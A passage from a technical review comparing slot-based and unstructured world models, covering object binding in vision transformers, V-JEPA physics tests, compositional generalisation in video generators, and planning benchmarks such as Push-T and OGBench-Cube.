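Slot models can also share that knowledge. C-SWM does so by applying the same transition rule to every slot, but this measure doesn't detect it. Even if both slots change in the same way, the similarity between the two changes is 0 because they occur in different parts of the code. C-SWM's lower score therefore doesn't show that it generalises less well across objects.

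Saanum and colleagues describe the benefit of a shared code as speculation, and they didn't test whether models that share more also predict better. One way to test this would be to train models on pushes to only some of the objects, then test them on pushes to the rest.

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, give a theoretical reason to expect limits on how much a code can share. They study a classifier that reads properties from an image's code using weighted sums. They require it to work on every combination of properties after training on only some of them, and to give the same answers with the same confidence whichever valid training set it had. For properties with two values each, they prove that the code must then be a sum of one vector per property:

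z = u₁ + u₂ + … + u_k

They also prove that changes to different properties must move the code in orthogonal directions, meaning at right angles to each other.

If the same standard applied to changes in objects, the code with shifts of (0.2, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.2) would fail, because those directions aren't at right angles. But a distributed code can meet the standard without slots. The shifts (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6) are at right angles even though each uses both units. Saanum and colleagues' measure would also exaggerate the overlap here because it ignores signs, which turns the shifts into (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), with a cosine similarity of 0.96.

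Uselis and colleagues found that the codes of several large image models, including CLIP and DINO, partly had this structure, and that models with more of it handled unseen combinations better. Their theory covers which properties are present in an image, but not which property belongs to which object, so it doesn't solve the binding problem.

### How far the result reaches

Like C-SWM's original tests, Saanum and colleagues' prediction test evaluates each model in its own latent space, so a model can score higher by leaving out details that are hard to predict. Suppose a model encoded only three of the five cubes in the cubes dataset but predicted those three perfectly. If the grid has 25 squares, three cubes can occupy it in 25 × 24 × 23 = 13,800 ways. If the final positions were evenly spread, the chance that any of the 999 other frames had those three cubes in the same places would be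 about 7%, so the model would pick the right frame about 93% of the time.

CWM evidently didn't do this on the cubes. If it had left out two of them, the classifier couldn't have identified which of the two had moved, and its accuracy would have been about 80% instead of nearly 100%. CWM might have left out more on Multi-dSprites and the MOVi datasets, where accuracy was about 70%. A decoder that recovered every object's position from both models' predictions would have settled the question by scoring the models on the same scale.

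The test trajectories were new, but the researchers didn't systematically withhold any combinations of properties from training. The results therefore don't show whether a model trained only on red cubes and blue balls could handle a blue cube or extra objects.

C-SWM is also an old and fairly simple slot model. It gets each slot from a fixed feature map, without the competition between slots that Slot Attention introduced. A better slot encoder might have beaten CWM on the MOVi scenes. But CWM's encoder was a small convolutional network trained from scratch, so a stronger unstructured encoder might have done better too. Saanum and colleagues suggest comparing larger slot models, such as VideoSAUR, with unstructured ones on natural videos.

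Despite these limits, the result shows that slots are not necessary for learning object motion in these simple worlds, since one model learned it without them. Whether they are necessary in realistic scenes depends partly on what larger unstructured models learn about objects.

### Object binding in pretrained vision transformers

A vision transformer such as DINOv2 has no slots, so any knowledge of which patches form an object has to come from training. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, looked for this knowledge with a probe, a small classifier trained on the outputs of a frozen network. Given the vectors x and y of two patches, the probe estimates the probability that they belong to the same object:

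p = σ(xᵀW₁ᵀW₂y + b)

The matrices W₁ and W₂ convert the patches into shorter vectors, whose dot product measures how well they match. σ turns the dot product into a probability. This probe worked much better than one that only added up weighted features, which suggests that the information lies in the relation between patches.

Most pairs of patches come from different objects, so a classifier that always predicted "different" would be right 72.6% of the time. The table gives the accuracy at each network's best layer.

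| Network | Pretraining | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Large | Matching different views of an image | 90.2% |
| Supervised ViT-Large | Predicting image labels | 84.2% |
| CLIP ViT-Large | Matching images with captions | 82.9% |
| MAE ViT-Large | Reconstructing hidden pixels | 76.3% |
| Always answering "different" | None | 72.6% |

DINOv2-Large made about two-thirds fewer errors than always giving the same answer would, while MAE made only about an eighth fewer. These networks all have the same general structure, so structure alone doesn't produce strong binding. The training task made a large difference, as it did in Saanum and colleagues' study.

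Li and colleagues also tested whether DINOv2 uses this information. At one layer, they took the part of each patch's vector that the probe relied on and shuffled it among the patches. They then retrained the part of the system that outlines individual objects, and its score fell from 35.1% to 28.2%. The shuffling also worsened DINOv2's pretraining loss. When they instead used the true masks to make the binding signal more consistent within each object, the score rose to 37.0%. The signal is therefore useful for separating objects, though the researchers didn't test it on reasoning or prediction.

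The overall accuracy doesn't show that the signal can be less reliable for similar objects. In a test image with three red cars and a red boat, the middle layers of DINOv2 were best at telling the cars apart, while later layers increasingly grouped all the cars together. A video model built on those later layers could have more trouble identifying which of two similar cars is turning.

Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, found that binding also weakens with distance. The probability that a probe correctly links two patches of the same object is roughly

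P(d) = a·exp(−d/λ) + c

where d is the distance between them in patches. For DINOv3 on a set of everyday photographs called COCO, the probability fell from 0.69 for the nearest patches to 0.44 for those more than 15 patches apart. The fitted λ was about 5.5, so the part that depends on distance halves roughly every four patches. A similar decline appeared in DINOv2 and CLIP.

As a result, parts of large objects are harder to link. On another set of photographs, the probe linked 97.5% of same-object pairs for objects covering two to four patches, but only 61.6% for objects covering 64 or more. Its accuracy at telling two objects apart was also 12 to 13 percentage points lower when they belonged to the same class, such as two cars. This gap remained after Singal accounted for distance and object size.

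A slot that works well would have an advantage here because it gathers all of an object's patches into one vector, however far apart they are. But slot models also benefit from the binding in pretrained networks. DINOSAUR and VideoSAUR group patches by their DINO features, so some of their success at finding objects may come from structure the unstructured encoder had already learned.

### Physics in V-JEPA models

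The pretrained networks in those tests process still images, but similar evidence exists for video. Meta's V-JEPA learns by predicting the features of hidden parts of a video from the rest. Its tokens describe fixed blocks of space and time instead of objects. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, tested it with a method from infant research. They showed the model two nearly identical videos, one of which contained an impossible event, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and vanishes. The model passed if its prediction error was higher for the impossible video.

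V-JEPA scored 98% on the IntPhys benchmark, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel, compared with 50% for guessing. Untrained networks and a model that predicts pixels did much worse on IntPhys. A version of V-JEPA trained on only 128 hours of unique video still scored over 70% on each property that IntPhys tests. Garrido and colleagues conclude that a model can acquire some intuitive physics without built-in knowledge of objects.

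V-JEPA was weakest on events where objects interact. On GRASP, it was reliably better than untrained networks at recognising that objects persist, fall and need support, but not at judging collisions or whether one solid object can pass through another. Predictors in slot models compare objects directly, so they might do better on these interactions. Garrido and colleagues didn't test a slot model, and they suggest other possible causes of V-JEPA's weakness, including a low frame rate and too few collisions in the training videos.

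The scores also depend heavily on how researchers run the test. Garrido and colleagues chose the number of past frames that gave the best result for each property. *Time-JEPA* (2026) used one fixed setting for every GRASP video and obtained only 50.7% for the original V-JEPA. In *Rethinking JEPA* (2025), one version of V-JEPA 2 scored 96.9% on IntPhys but 53.0% on GRASP.

More realistic videos are much harder. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) contains photorealistic scenes with moving cameras and objects that pass out of sight. The table compares results on the two benchmarks.

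| Model | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% | 54.7% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% | 56.4% |
| People | Not given | 96.4% | 92.4% |

Near-perfect accuracy on simple scenes was therefore weak evidence of good performance on complex ones. The models' main-set scores are also the best from about a dozen runs with different settings, so they are slightly inflated.

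Prediction error may be a poor measure of what such a model has learned about physics. In *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims in Video World Models?*, Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026) simulated a ball falling towards either a solid platform or an opening. In each case, the ball either stopped at the height of the platform or continued falling. The ball should stop on the platform and fall through the opening, so the other two outcomes are physically impossible. V-JEPA 2's average error was higher for stopping in both cases. With one error threshold for all the videos, the method scored 80.7% for the opening but only 27.1% for the platform, or 53.9% overall.

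In a separate test, a classifier trained on V-JEPA 2's features did somewhat better, scoring 57.9% on IntPhys 2. A classifier trained the same way on the features of a model that predicts pixels scored 49.2%. Hristov and colleagues conclude that a model can contain some physical information even when its prediction error doesn't reliably reveal it. This is another reason to use a common, external measure when comparing models such as CWM and C-SWM.

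In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) trained probes on each layer of V-JEPA 2 to separate possible from impossible IntPhys videos. Accuracy was close to 50% in the early layers, then jumped to between 85% and 95% about a third of the way through the network. It peaked in the middle layers and declined towards the output. A predictor that uses only the final layer might therefore miss some of the information in the middle layers.

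In V-JEPA 2, an object's direction of motion became readable at the same depth as the difference between possible and impossible events. Many patches carried information about direction, whereas an ideal slot would store it in one place. The researchers had to adjust dozens of dimensions together to change the direction the network represented. The network therefore uses a distributed code for motion, at least in the simple scenes they studied.

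These results only partly support the idea that shared codes help models reuse knowledge. Joseph and colleagues found that the dimensions for motion direction were almost orthogonal to those for judging whether events are possible. The network seems to have learned largely separate codes for the two tasks, even though knowing an object's direction should help it recognise an impossible reversal. However, Saanum and colleagues' hypothesis is about sharing between objects rather than between tasks.

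### New combinations in video generators

Video generators provide a more direct test of new combinations. In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained diffusion models, which create video by gradually removing noise. These models represent video as patches in space and time, without slots. The researchers used the PHYRE simulator to create scenes with a red ball and four of eight other object types, such as jars, bars and grey balls. They kept ten of the 70 possible combinations of four types for testing.

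People then judged whether the generated videos broke the laws of physics. For the largest model in this experiment, the table gives the share of videos they judged abnormal.

| Combinations in training | Familiar combinations | New combinations |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3% | 67% |
| 30 | 3% | 18% |
| 60 | 2% | 10% |

The six combinations in the smallest training set included every pair of object types, but the model still usually failed when a new scene combined familiar pairs. With 60 combinations, it produced far fewer abnormal videos. All the models trained for the same number of steps, so extra training time doesn't explain the improvement. The number of videos also rose, from 600,000 to 6 million, but Kang and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to the greater variety of combinations. Model size also mattered, since a smaller model trained on all 60 combinations produced abnormal videos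 24% of the time.

This pattern fits the view that an unstructured network can learn to handle new combinations if its training data are varied enough. Slots might still help when data are limited, but the experiment had no slot model, so it can't show whether they would have reduced the 67% failure rate with six combinations.

In a simpler experiment, Kang and colleagues trained a model on videos of red balls and blue squares moving at constant speed. They then gave it the first few frames of a video with a blue ball or a red square. In all 1,400 tests, the blue ball turned into a square or the red square turned into a ball. Every object in the training videos had kept its shape, but the model changed the shape to match the one it had seen with that colour. In similar tests with other properties, the model generally preserved colour over size, size over speed, and speed over shape.

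More data also did little to help with values outside the training range. For a ball moving at constant speed, a model with 310 million parameters trained on 3 million videos had an average speed error of 0.012 within the range and 0.427 outside it. A larger model did no better outside the range. But the models could combine familiar events. One trained on videos in which a square or a ball moved, but never both, correctly predicted what happened when they moved together.

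The training objective can determine whether a generator succeeds on new combinations, even with the same data. *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (Farid, Sahay and colleagues, 2025) withheld some combinations of properties such as shape, colour and size from training, then compared generators that predict continuous values with MaskGIT, which chooses each part of an image from a fixed list of codes. The continuous models were consistently better at producing the withheld combinations. Most of the improvement came from replacing MaskGIT's choice from a list with a prediction of continuous values. The same pattern appeared in simulated videos of objects.

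When Farid and colleagues randomly left out 10% of the properties in the descriptions of training images, the continuous model also typically failed on some new combinations, even though the test descriptions were complete. Captions for real videos leave out far more. This may be one reason that text-to-video models still do worse on prompts that combine several objects, properties and actions, a weakness that *Compositional Video Generation via Inference-Time Guidance* (2026) describes.

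## Do slots help prediction and planning when other parts are held equal?

The training objective strongly affects what models learn, with or without slots. On the third view, slots help only if the objective suits them and each slot cleanly holds one object. Researchers who hold this view disagree about which condition matters more. Nam and colleagues emphasise the objective, because a predictor can lower its loss by continuing each object's motion without learning how objects affect one another. Nazirjonov and colleagues argue that slot quality matters more and that good slots make special objectives unnecessary.

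Both groups tested their claims on planning, often using two unstructured models, DINO-WM and LeWM, as baselines. DINO-WM predicts how the 196 patch tokens of a frozen DINOv2 network change after an action. LeWM compresses each frame into a single vector of 192 numbers and learns its encoder and predictor together from pixels. A penalty pushes LeWM's vectors towards a standard Gaussian distribution, which discourages the encoder from mapping every frame to the same vector.

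The planner is usually the cross-entropy method. It samples 300 action sequences, uses the model to roll out each one, and keeps the 30 whose predicted final codes are closest to the goal's code. It then samples 300 new sequences from a distribution fitted to those 30, and continues this way for 30 rounds in total. One plan therefore takes 9,000 rollouts, so the compute needed for each prediction matters a great deal. Success on Push-T requires a position within 20 units of the goal, in a workspace about 450 units wide, and a block angle within 20 degrees of the goal's.

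### Hiding an object's past

C-JEPA, a model by Nam and colleagues, takes slots from a frozen VideoSAUR encoder and changes how the predictor is trained. Training hides the recent past of some objects, and the predictor has to fill it in as well as predict future slots.

Suppose a red cube strikes a blue ball over three frames. C-JEPA might keep the ball's slot in the first frame and replace it in the other two with a placeholder:

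z̃ᵢ(τ) = φ(zᵢ(t₀)) + e(τ)

Here zᵢ(t₀) is the ball's slot in the first frame, φ is a learned linear map, and e(τ) is a learned vector that includes the time τ. The loss is the squared distance between the predicted and true slots, summed over the hidden past and the future. The cube's slots remain visible, so a sudden change in the cube's motion is evidence about where the ball went. At test time, C-JEPA receives the whole past and predicts only the future.

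C-JEPA needs the first-frame slot as an identity anchor because slots have no fixed order and the predictor gives them no position codes. Without an anchor, the placeholders for the ball and the table in the same frame would be identical, and the predictor would have no information about which object to fill in.

Nam and colleagues also prove a simple result about this loss. The prediction of a hidden slot that minimises squared error is the slot's average value given everything visible. If another object provides information about the hidden one that no other input does, a predictor that ignores that object can't reach the lowest possible loss. However, the visible inputs can include actions and readings from the robot's own sensors. If these are enough to predict the hidden slot, the result doesn't guarantee that the predictor will learn about collisions.

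### From patches to slots on Push-T

Nam and colleagues compared four models built on the same frozen DINOv2 features to separate the effect of slots from that of the objective.

| Model | Code | Predictor and training | Push-T success |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | Patches | Predicts the next frame from earlier ones | 91.3% |
| OC-DINO-WM | Slots | Same as DINO-WM | 60.7% |
| OC-JEPA | Slots | Fills in all future slots jointly | 76.0% |
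| C-JEPA | Slots | Same as OC-JEPA, with one object's past hidden | 88.7% |

The first two rows compare slots with patches most closely, and slots scored more than 30 points lower. Changing the predictor closed half of that gap, and hiding objects closed most of the rest. The remaining gap between C-JEPA and DINO-WM is small. If the success rates come from 50 attempts with each of three random seeds, as the timing results do, it is four attempts out of 150. A version of DINO-WM with a slightly different DINOv2 network scored 88.0%.

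These results show that a better objective can make a weak slot model perform well, but not that slots benefit more from it than patches would. Nam and colleagues didn't run the most informative comparison, which would be to train a patch model with C-JEPA's predictor or with hidden regions. DINO-WM might also have improved with these changes.

Other differences make the comparison less exact. C-JEPA gives actions and sensor readings their own tokens, whereas DINO-WM attaches them to the patch vectors. Nam and colleagues found that separate tokens worked better for slots. They also trained the slot encoder on a version of Push-T in which every object moves at random, so it saw more varied scenes. The slot models trained for 30 epochs (passes through the data) and DINO-WM for ten, but this probably didn't put DINO-WM at a disadvantage, since longer training didn't improve it and often made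 it worse.

The clearest benefit of slots was that they reduced computation. DINO-WM represents each frame with 196 patches of 384 numbers each, or 75,264 numbers in total. C-JEPA uses four slots, an action token and a sensor token, each with 128 numbers, for a total of 768, or 1.02% as many. On the same graphics processor, 50 attempts took 673 seconds with C-JEPA and 5,763 seconds with DINO-WM, so C-JEPA was about 8.6 times as fast, though its success rate was slightly lower.

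Slots are more compact than patches, but not more compact than every unstructured code. LeWM's single vector has a quarter as many numbers as C-JEPA's six tokens, so whether slots are worth using also depends on whether they lead to more successful plans than a single vector does.

### Counterfactual questions on CLEVRER

Hiding objects brought a larger gain on CLEVRER's counterfactual questions. Nam and colleagues rolled each video forward with C-JEPA and passed the slots to Aloe, the question-answering network that Wu and colleagues used with SlotFormer. A question counted as correct only if Aloe judged every option correctly. The table gives accuracy for two slot encoders, each with seven slots.

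| Objects hidden in training | VideoSAUR slots | SAVi slots |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.7% | 41.1% |
| 1 | 49.7% | 43.1% |
| 2 | 50.3% | 60.2% |
| 3 | 63.6% | 43.8% |
| 4 | 68.8% | 34.1% |

With VideoSAUR, accuracy rose from 47.7% to 68.8% while the architecture stayed the same. With SAVi, hiding two objects gave the best result, and hiding four was worse than hiding none. The right number of objects to hide therefore depends on the encoder.

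Most of the counterfactual gain from hiding whole objects seems to come from having to fill in missing slots of any kind. In another test with VideoSAUR, Nam and colleagues hid the same share of slot vectors but chose them at random, regardless of which object they described. With just over half the vectors hidden, counterfactual accuracy was 68.9%, compared with 68.8% when four whole objects were hidden. Hiding blocks of neighbouring vectors gave 69.8%. Hiding whole objects did better on questions about what would happen next (86.9%, against 82.2% for random vectors and 82.9% for blocks), and its results improved more steadily as more was hidden.

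Nam and colleagues tested no unstructured model on CLEVRER because, they say, Aloe expects object vectors as input. The experiment therefore shows the value of the objective only among slot models. Their slot baselines may also be weak. In their rerun, SlotFormer scored 83.7% on predictive questions when they counted each option separately and 70.8% when they required every option to be right. Wu and colleagues reported 93.3%, but the two groups tested on different portions of the dataset, so the scores aren't strictly comparable.

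### Does planning improve as slots improve?

C-JEPA's success on Push-T puzzled Nazirjonov and colleagues because its VideoSAUR slots were visibly poor, with objects split between slots and mixed with the background. If having a separate code for each object is what helps planning, C-JEPA should plan badly with such slots.

To test whether better slots improve planning, one study took a SlotContrast encoder at several points in its training, when its slots ranged from poor to good. For each version, it trained the same kind of predictor and used the same planner. On Push-T, planning success correlated strongly with slot quality (0.96 with FG-ARI and 0.94 with mBO, both computed over whole videos), though the gains levelled off once the slots were good.

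This is strong evidence that better training of the slot encoder improves planning, but weaker evidence that cleaner masks are the reason. The slots may also have encoded positions and angles more precisely as the encoder trained, and the experiment can't separate the two improvements.

Slots with poor masks can still contain the precise information a planner needs. In *Do-JEPA*, Resani and Shi (2026) took C-JEPA's own frozen VideoSAUR encoder for Push-T and fitted simple weighted sums of its slot values to recover the block's position and angle. The results were accurate to within 4.9 pixels and 0.026 radians, or about 1.5 degrees. The poor masks may have made this information harder for a predictor to use, because it lay across several slots.

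*GOLeWM* gives another reason for caution, because better masks did not improve its planning score. One of its losses encourages each slot to pick out similar visual content in every frame. Removing this loss made the masks worse, but the model still reached 97.0% on Push-T, compared with 96.1% for the full version. Both scores are near the ceiling, so there was little room for better masks to help.

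Mask scores also predicted planning success poorly on OGBench-Cube, where a robot arm moves a small cube in three dimensions. Success levelled off early in the sweep. The arm is large and easy to separate from the background, so it dominates the scores, while the cube that determines success contributes little. The task is also forgiving, since random actions succeed 48% of the time, compared with 2% on Push-T.

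### The disagreement about masking

Nazirjonov and colleagues then tested whether good slots still need C-JEPA's hidden objects, and whether they need proprioception, which is readings of the robot's own position and movement. The table gives planning success on Push-T, averaged over three random seeds.

| Slot encoder | Proprioception | No slots hidden | One hidden | Two hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
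| SlotContrast | Yes | 85.3% | 82.7% | 82.7% |
| SlotContrast | No | 84.7% | 72.0% | 34.0% |
| VideoSAUR | Yes | 73.3% | 85.3% | 83.3% |
| VideoSAUR | No | 74.7% | 52.0% | 49.3% |

With SlotContrast, the model reached 84.7% without hidden objects or proprioception, about the same as the full C-JEPA recipe with VideoSAUR (85.3%). SlotContrast's ten-point advantage over VideoSAUR in the simplest setting may come partly from a change of encoder rather than the grouping method, because Nazirjonov and colleagues also replaced DINOv2 with DINOv3 in their SlotContrast encoder.

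The two studies found similar gains where their experiments overlap. With VideoSAUR slots and proprioception, hiding an object raised success by 12.7 points in Nam and colleagues' study and by 12.0 points in Nazirjonov and colleagues' study. Nam and colleagues say that hiding objects forces the predictor to learn how objects interact, but Nazirjonov and colleagues suspect a shortcut, because hiding objects helped only when the model had proprioception and weak slots. If the hidden slot contains the agent, for instance, the predictor can fill it in from the sensor readings, which give the agent's position, without using any information about the block.

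Resani and Shi's results fit the second explanation. They re-implemented C-JEPA's masking on the same slots, but their predictor received only images and actions. In a comparison with one random seed, hiding objects increased the error in the block's predicted position from 36.7 to 40.4 pixels. This tested prediction rather than planning, and it was harder than usual because they reversed a correlation from the training data between a pattern around the image border and contact between the agent and the block.

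But the shortcut can't explain everything, because hiding objects still helped on CLEVRER, which has no robot and no proprioception. The number of objects may also matter. CLEVRER scenes usually contain several moving objects, so hiding two of seven slots leaves plenty of evidence, and masking may teach the model how objects interact. Push-T has only the agent, the block and a fixed target. Hiding two of its four slots at random conceals the agent half the time and sometimes conceals both moving objects, so masking may mostly remove essential information there.

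Two experiments would help decide this. The simpler one is to repeat the CLEVRER test with SlotContrast slots. If good slots remove the benefit of masking objects there too, masking mainly compensates for weak slots. If the counterfactual gain remains, the predictor learns something from masking that good slots don't provide.

The other experiment needs a pushing task with several loose objects that can collide. Researchers could test both encoders with and without proprioception, as Nazirjonov and colleagues did, but hide only loose objects, never the agent. The agent's sensors would provide little information about the hidden objects, and a gain without proprioception would support Nam and colleagues' account. Researchers should score true object positions after collisions as well as planning success. Adding a patch model with equivalent regions hidden would show whether the benefit depends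 on slots.

### Better predictions don't always make better plans

Resani and Shi's own method, Do-JEPA, changes the training data as well as the objective. It saves the state of a simulator, then runs it forward twice, once with an action and once with a reference action, such as doing nothing. The model learns to predict the difference between the two outcomes:

Δz = z(action) − z(reference)

Unlike C-JEPA, which hides part of what happened, Do-JEPA shows what would have happened under a different action. The two runs differ only in the action, so any difference between their outcomes is the effect of that action.

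On C-JEPA's slots, with three random seeds, the error in the block's position was 39.0 pixels with masking and 27.2 with Do-JEPA. But Do-JEPA also learned from extra simulator runs, and a control model that received the same runs as ordinary training examples had an error of 24.9 pixels. The extra data therefore explain the improvement in this measure, and Do-JEPA's comparison of outcomes added nothing to it. Do-JEPA was slightly better than the control at detecting whether an action would move the block.

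The effect loss doesn't depend on slots. When Resani and Shi used it to fine-tune LeWM, which has a single vector instead of slots, the error in predicted effects fell by 28.4% relative to a control trained on the same data. But the lower error didn't improve planning. In an initial run, planning success fell from 94% to 54% after fine-tuning with the effect loss, and to 58% in the control. Freezing the original model and training a small correction to its predictions preserved planning success but didn't improve it.

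A planner searches for action sequences with good predicted outcomes, so it often tries sequences unlike those in the training data. A model can become more accurate on average and still predict the outcomes of these sequences badly enough that the planner chooses poor actions. Prediction scores are therefore not reliable evidence of whether slots or patches work better for planning.

### Slots against a single vector

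*GOLeWM* makes an unusually close comparison because its model predicts both slots and a global vector that combines them, and the planner can compare either prediction with the goal. The table gives success rates on four tasks, including those for a version of the model that learned its slots by reconstructing images.

| Task | LeWM | DINO-WM | *GOLeWM*, global vector | *GOLeWM*, slots | Slots trained by reconstruction |
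|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-Room (navigation) | 84.3% | 100.0% | 89.8% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Reacher (arm pose) | 82.7% | 79.0% | 83.0% | 83.6% | 84.7% |
| Push-T | 84.7% | 74.0% | 88.1% | 96.1% | 81.0% |
| OGBench-Cube | 67.3% | 86.0% | 71.3% | 92.0% | 63.9% |
| Average | 79.8% | 84.8% | 83.1% | 92.9% | 82.3% |

Planning with slots rather than a global vector raised the average from 83.1% to 92.9%, with the largest gain on OGBench-Cube. Both versions used the same encoder, training data and search settings, but their predictors differed in design, and the slot predictor was one layer deeper. The global vector also summarises slots, so the comparison doesn't test a model that never had them. Still, it is good evidence that keeping objects separate during prediction can help a planner.

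The last column suggests that the benefit depends on how the slots are trained. Slots trained with image reconstruction instead of global prediction did no better on average than the global vector. They matched *GOLeWM*'s slots on the two simpler tasks but were 15 points worse on Push-T and 28 points worse on OGBench-Cube. Without the global prediction loss, success on Push-T fell to 56.0%.

The figures for LeWM and DINO-WM come from earlier published tests with matching settings. DINO-WM's 74.0% on Push-T is far below the 91.3% that Nam and colleagues obtained. One important difference is that the lower figure comes from a version without proprioception (the agent's sensor readings). A slot model that uses only images can therefore look better or worse than DINO-WM, depending on whether DINO-WM also receives those readings.

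Spieler and colleagues made a similar comparison on four robot tasks with Slot-MPC, which uses a SAVi encoder trained on images from random exploration. Slot-MPC plans by gradient descent rather than by sampling hundreds of action sequences. A policy trained to imitate expert demonstrations proposes one sequence, and the planner adjusts it to bring the predicted slots closer to those of the goal image. The control replaces SAVi with an ordinary convolutional autoencoder and leaves the rest of the system unchanged. Each success rate comes from 50 attempts.

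| Version | Button Press | Lever Pull | Stack | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot-MPC | 64% | 52% | 42% | 22% |
| One vector instead of slots | 62% | 48% | 20% | 4% |
| Slots and imitation policy, no planning | 64% | 52% | 36% | 18% |
| Slots and planning, no imitation policy | 32% | 18% | 0% | 0% |
| Slots with a sampling planner | 4% | 4% | 0% | 0% |

Slots made almost no difference to pressing a button or pulling a lever. They helped more on two tasks where the robot has to bring separate objects together, with 11 more successes out of 50 in stacking one block on another and nine more in placing a square nut on a rod.

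This advantage may come mainly from slots giving the imitation policy a better description of the current scene, rather than from better prediction. The policy also reads the slots, and without planning it achieved most of the full system's success. Planning added three successes on one task and two on the other. Running the single-vector policy without planning would have separated the two effects, but Spieler and colleagues don't report that test.

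The comparison with DINO-WM is less informative because DINO-WM used a different planner and had no imitation policy to suggest a starting point. DINO-WM failed every attempt on all four tasks, but Slot-MPC also failed every attempt at the two harder tasks when it had no policy. With goals only 25 steps away, which suit DINO-WM better, DINO-WM succeeded in 56% of attempts at Button Press and 10% at Lever Pull, compared with 80% and 86% for Slot-MPC.

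Slot-MPC planned much faster than DINO-WM, taking 0.42 seconds per planning step on the first two tasks compared with 144 seconds. Slots account for only part of this difference. The same slot model took 4.22 seconds with a sampling planner, so the gradient method alone made it ten times as fast. Slot-MPC's sampling planner also considered only 64 sequences per round for five rounds. Spieler and colleagues give no planning time for the single-vector version, so it is unclear whether slots save time over a compact unstructured representation.

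### Learning from rewards

Slots might also reduce the number of steps an agent needs in reinforcement learning, where it learns from rewards as it acts. *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Vakhitov, Ugadiarov and colleagues, 2026) adapts UniZero, an existing method that represents each observation as one vector. The adapted model, COMET, represents the scene as slots and keeps UniZero's general training procedure. Both models use a learned predictor to explore a tree of possible actions and choose a promising one.

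Across eight tasks, including block lifting, cube pushing and a shooting game, COMET averaged a higher score early in training than both single-vector baselines and other slot-based agents. This is evidence that COMET learns faster, but the final agent may not be better.

The shared training procedure makes this a closer comparison than most, but COMET differs from UniZero in more than its use of slots. Its slot encoder was pretrained on images from random play, and the choice of encoder varied between tasks. COMET also learns a weight for how relevant each slot is to the current decision. Vakhitov and colleagues also made the predictor combine the action with each slot separately, because generating all the next slots from one action vector worked poorly. Comparing COMET with a single-vector agent that also has a pretrained encoder would better isolate the benefit of slots.

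Spieler and colleagues also tested DreamerV3, a whole-scene model that learns from rewards. Both it and Slot-MPC scored 64% on Button Press, and DreamerV3 scored slightly higher on Lever Pull (56% against 52%). Slot-MPC did better on Stack (42% against 30%) and Square (22% against 0%). The two models learned from different information, since DreamerV3 practised each task for one to five million steps, whereas Slot-MPC used recorded data and expert demonstrations.

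### Robustness to changes in appearance and shape

To test planning in scenes that look different from the training data, Nazirjonov and colleagues trained their SlotContrast model, DINO-WM and LeWM on one version of each environment, then changed one feature at a time. On Push-T they changed colours, added a distracting object, scaled objects to 0.5 or 1.5 times their original size, and altered their shapes. On OGBench-Cube they changed the cube's colour and size, the arm's colour, the floor, the lighting and the camera angle.

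When objects on Push-T changed in appearance, the slot model kept the highest success rate, DINO-WM's fell moderately, and LeWM's collapsed. A new background colour lowered all three models' success rates, LeWM's most of all. On OGBench-Cube, the slot model and DINO-WM stayed close to their original success rates after every change. LeWM's success rate held up fairly well when the cube or arm changed, but a different floor colour or a five-degree camera turn brought it close to the 48% that random actions achieve.

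Both robust models use frozen pretrained features, but only one has slots. Nazirjonov and colleagues therefore conclude that pretraining is probably the main source of robustness to changes in appearance. The slot model's lead over DINO-WM on Push-T could come from its slots or from its newer DINOv3 features, since DINO-WM used DINOv2.

LeWM used a single vector and had no pretraining, so either could explain its failures. Testing a model that compresses frozen DINO features into one vector would separate these explanations. If that model stayed robust, the number of vectors would matter much less than where the features came from.

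All three models failed when tested on new block shapes. A square or L-shaped block responds differently to a push than a T-shaped one, so recognising the new block isn't enough to predict its motion. The models had trained on only one block shape, so the test doesn't show whether slots would help a model trained on several.

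## Do slots help with unseen combinations of properties?

The planners that failed on new block shapes had trained on only one shape. A fairer test trains a model on many shapes, colours and sizes but withholds some combinations of them. Slots have no obvious advantage here. If every cube in training was red, a blue cube is a new combination within a single slot, and the formal guarantees don't cover that case.

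### Separate objects, tangled properties

Suppose each slot holds two numbers, and a model has trained on red cubes, red balls and blue balls. The table shows two codes it might have learned.

| Object | Factored code | Tangled code |
|---|---|---|
| Red cube | (1, 1) | (2, 0) |
| Red ball | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Blue ball | (0, 0) | (2, 2) |
| Blue cube (not in training) | (0, 1) | (1, 2) |

In the factored code, the first number gives the colour and the second the shape. Changing a red ball to a blue one adds (−1, 0) to its code. Adding the same amount to the red cube's code gives (0, 1), the right code for a blue cube. In the tangled code, the change from red ball to blue ball is (2, 1). Adding that to the red cube's code gives (4, 1), but the encoder outputs (1, 2) for a blue cube. A network that reads the tangled code could handle all three familiar objects perfectly and still misread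 the blue cube.

Both codes put exactly one object in each slot, so mask scores such as FG-ARI can't distinguish them. Slot Attention makes slots compete for patches, but it has no similar mechanism for separating colour from shape within a slot. A decoder can learn to draw familiar objects from either code.

The factored code is a sum of one vector per property, the structure that Uselis and colleagues studied. An earlier paper by the same group, *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025), proves that with such a code, two training combinations for each property value are enough for perfect generalisation to the remaining combinations. In its experiments on images of single objects, encoders learned such codes only when the training data contained very diverse combinations. With little diversity, they relied on spurious features, and more images of the same combinations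 didn't help.

### Questions about objects with new combinations

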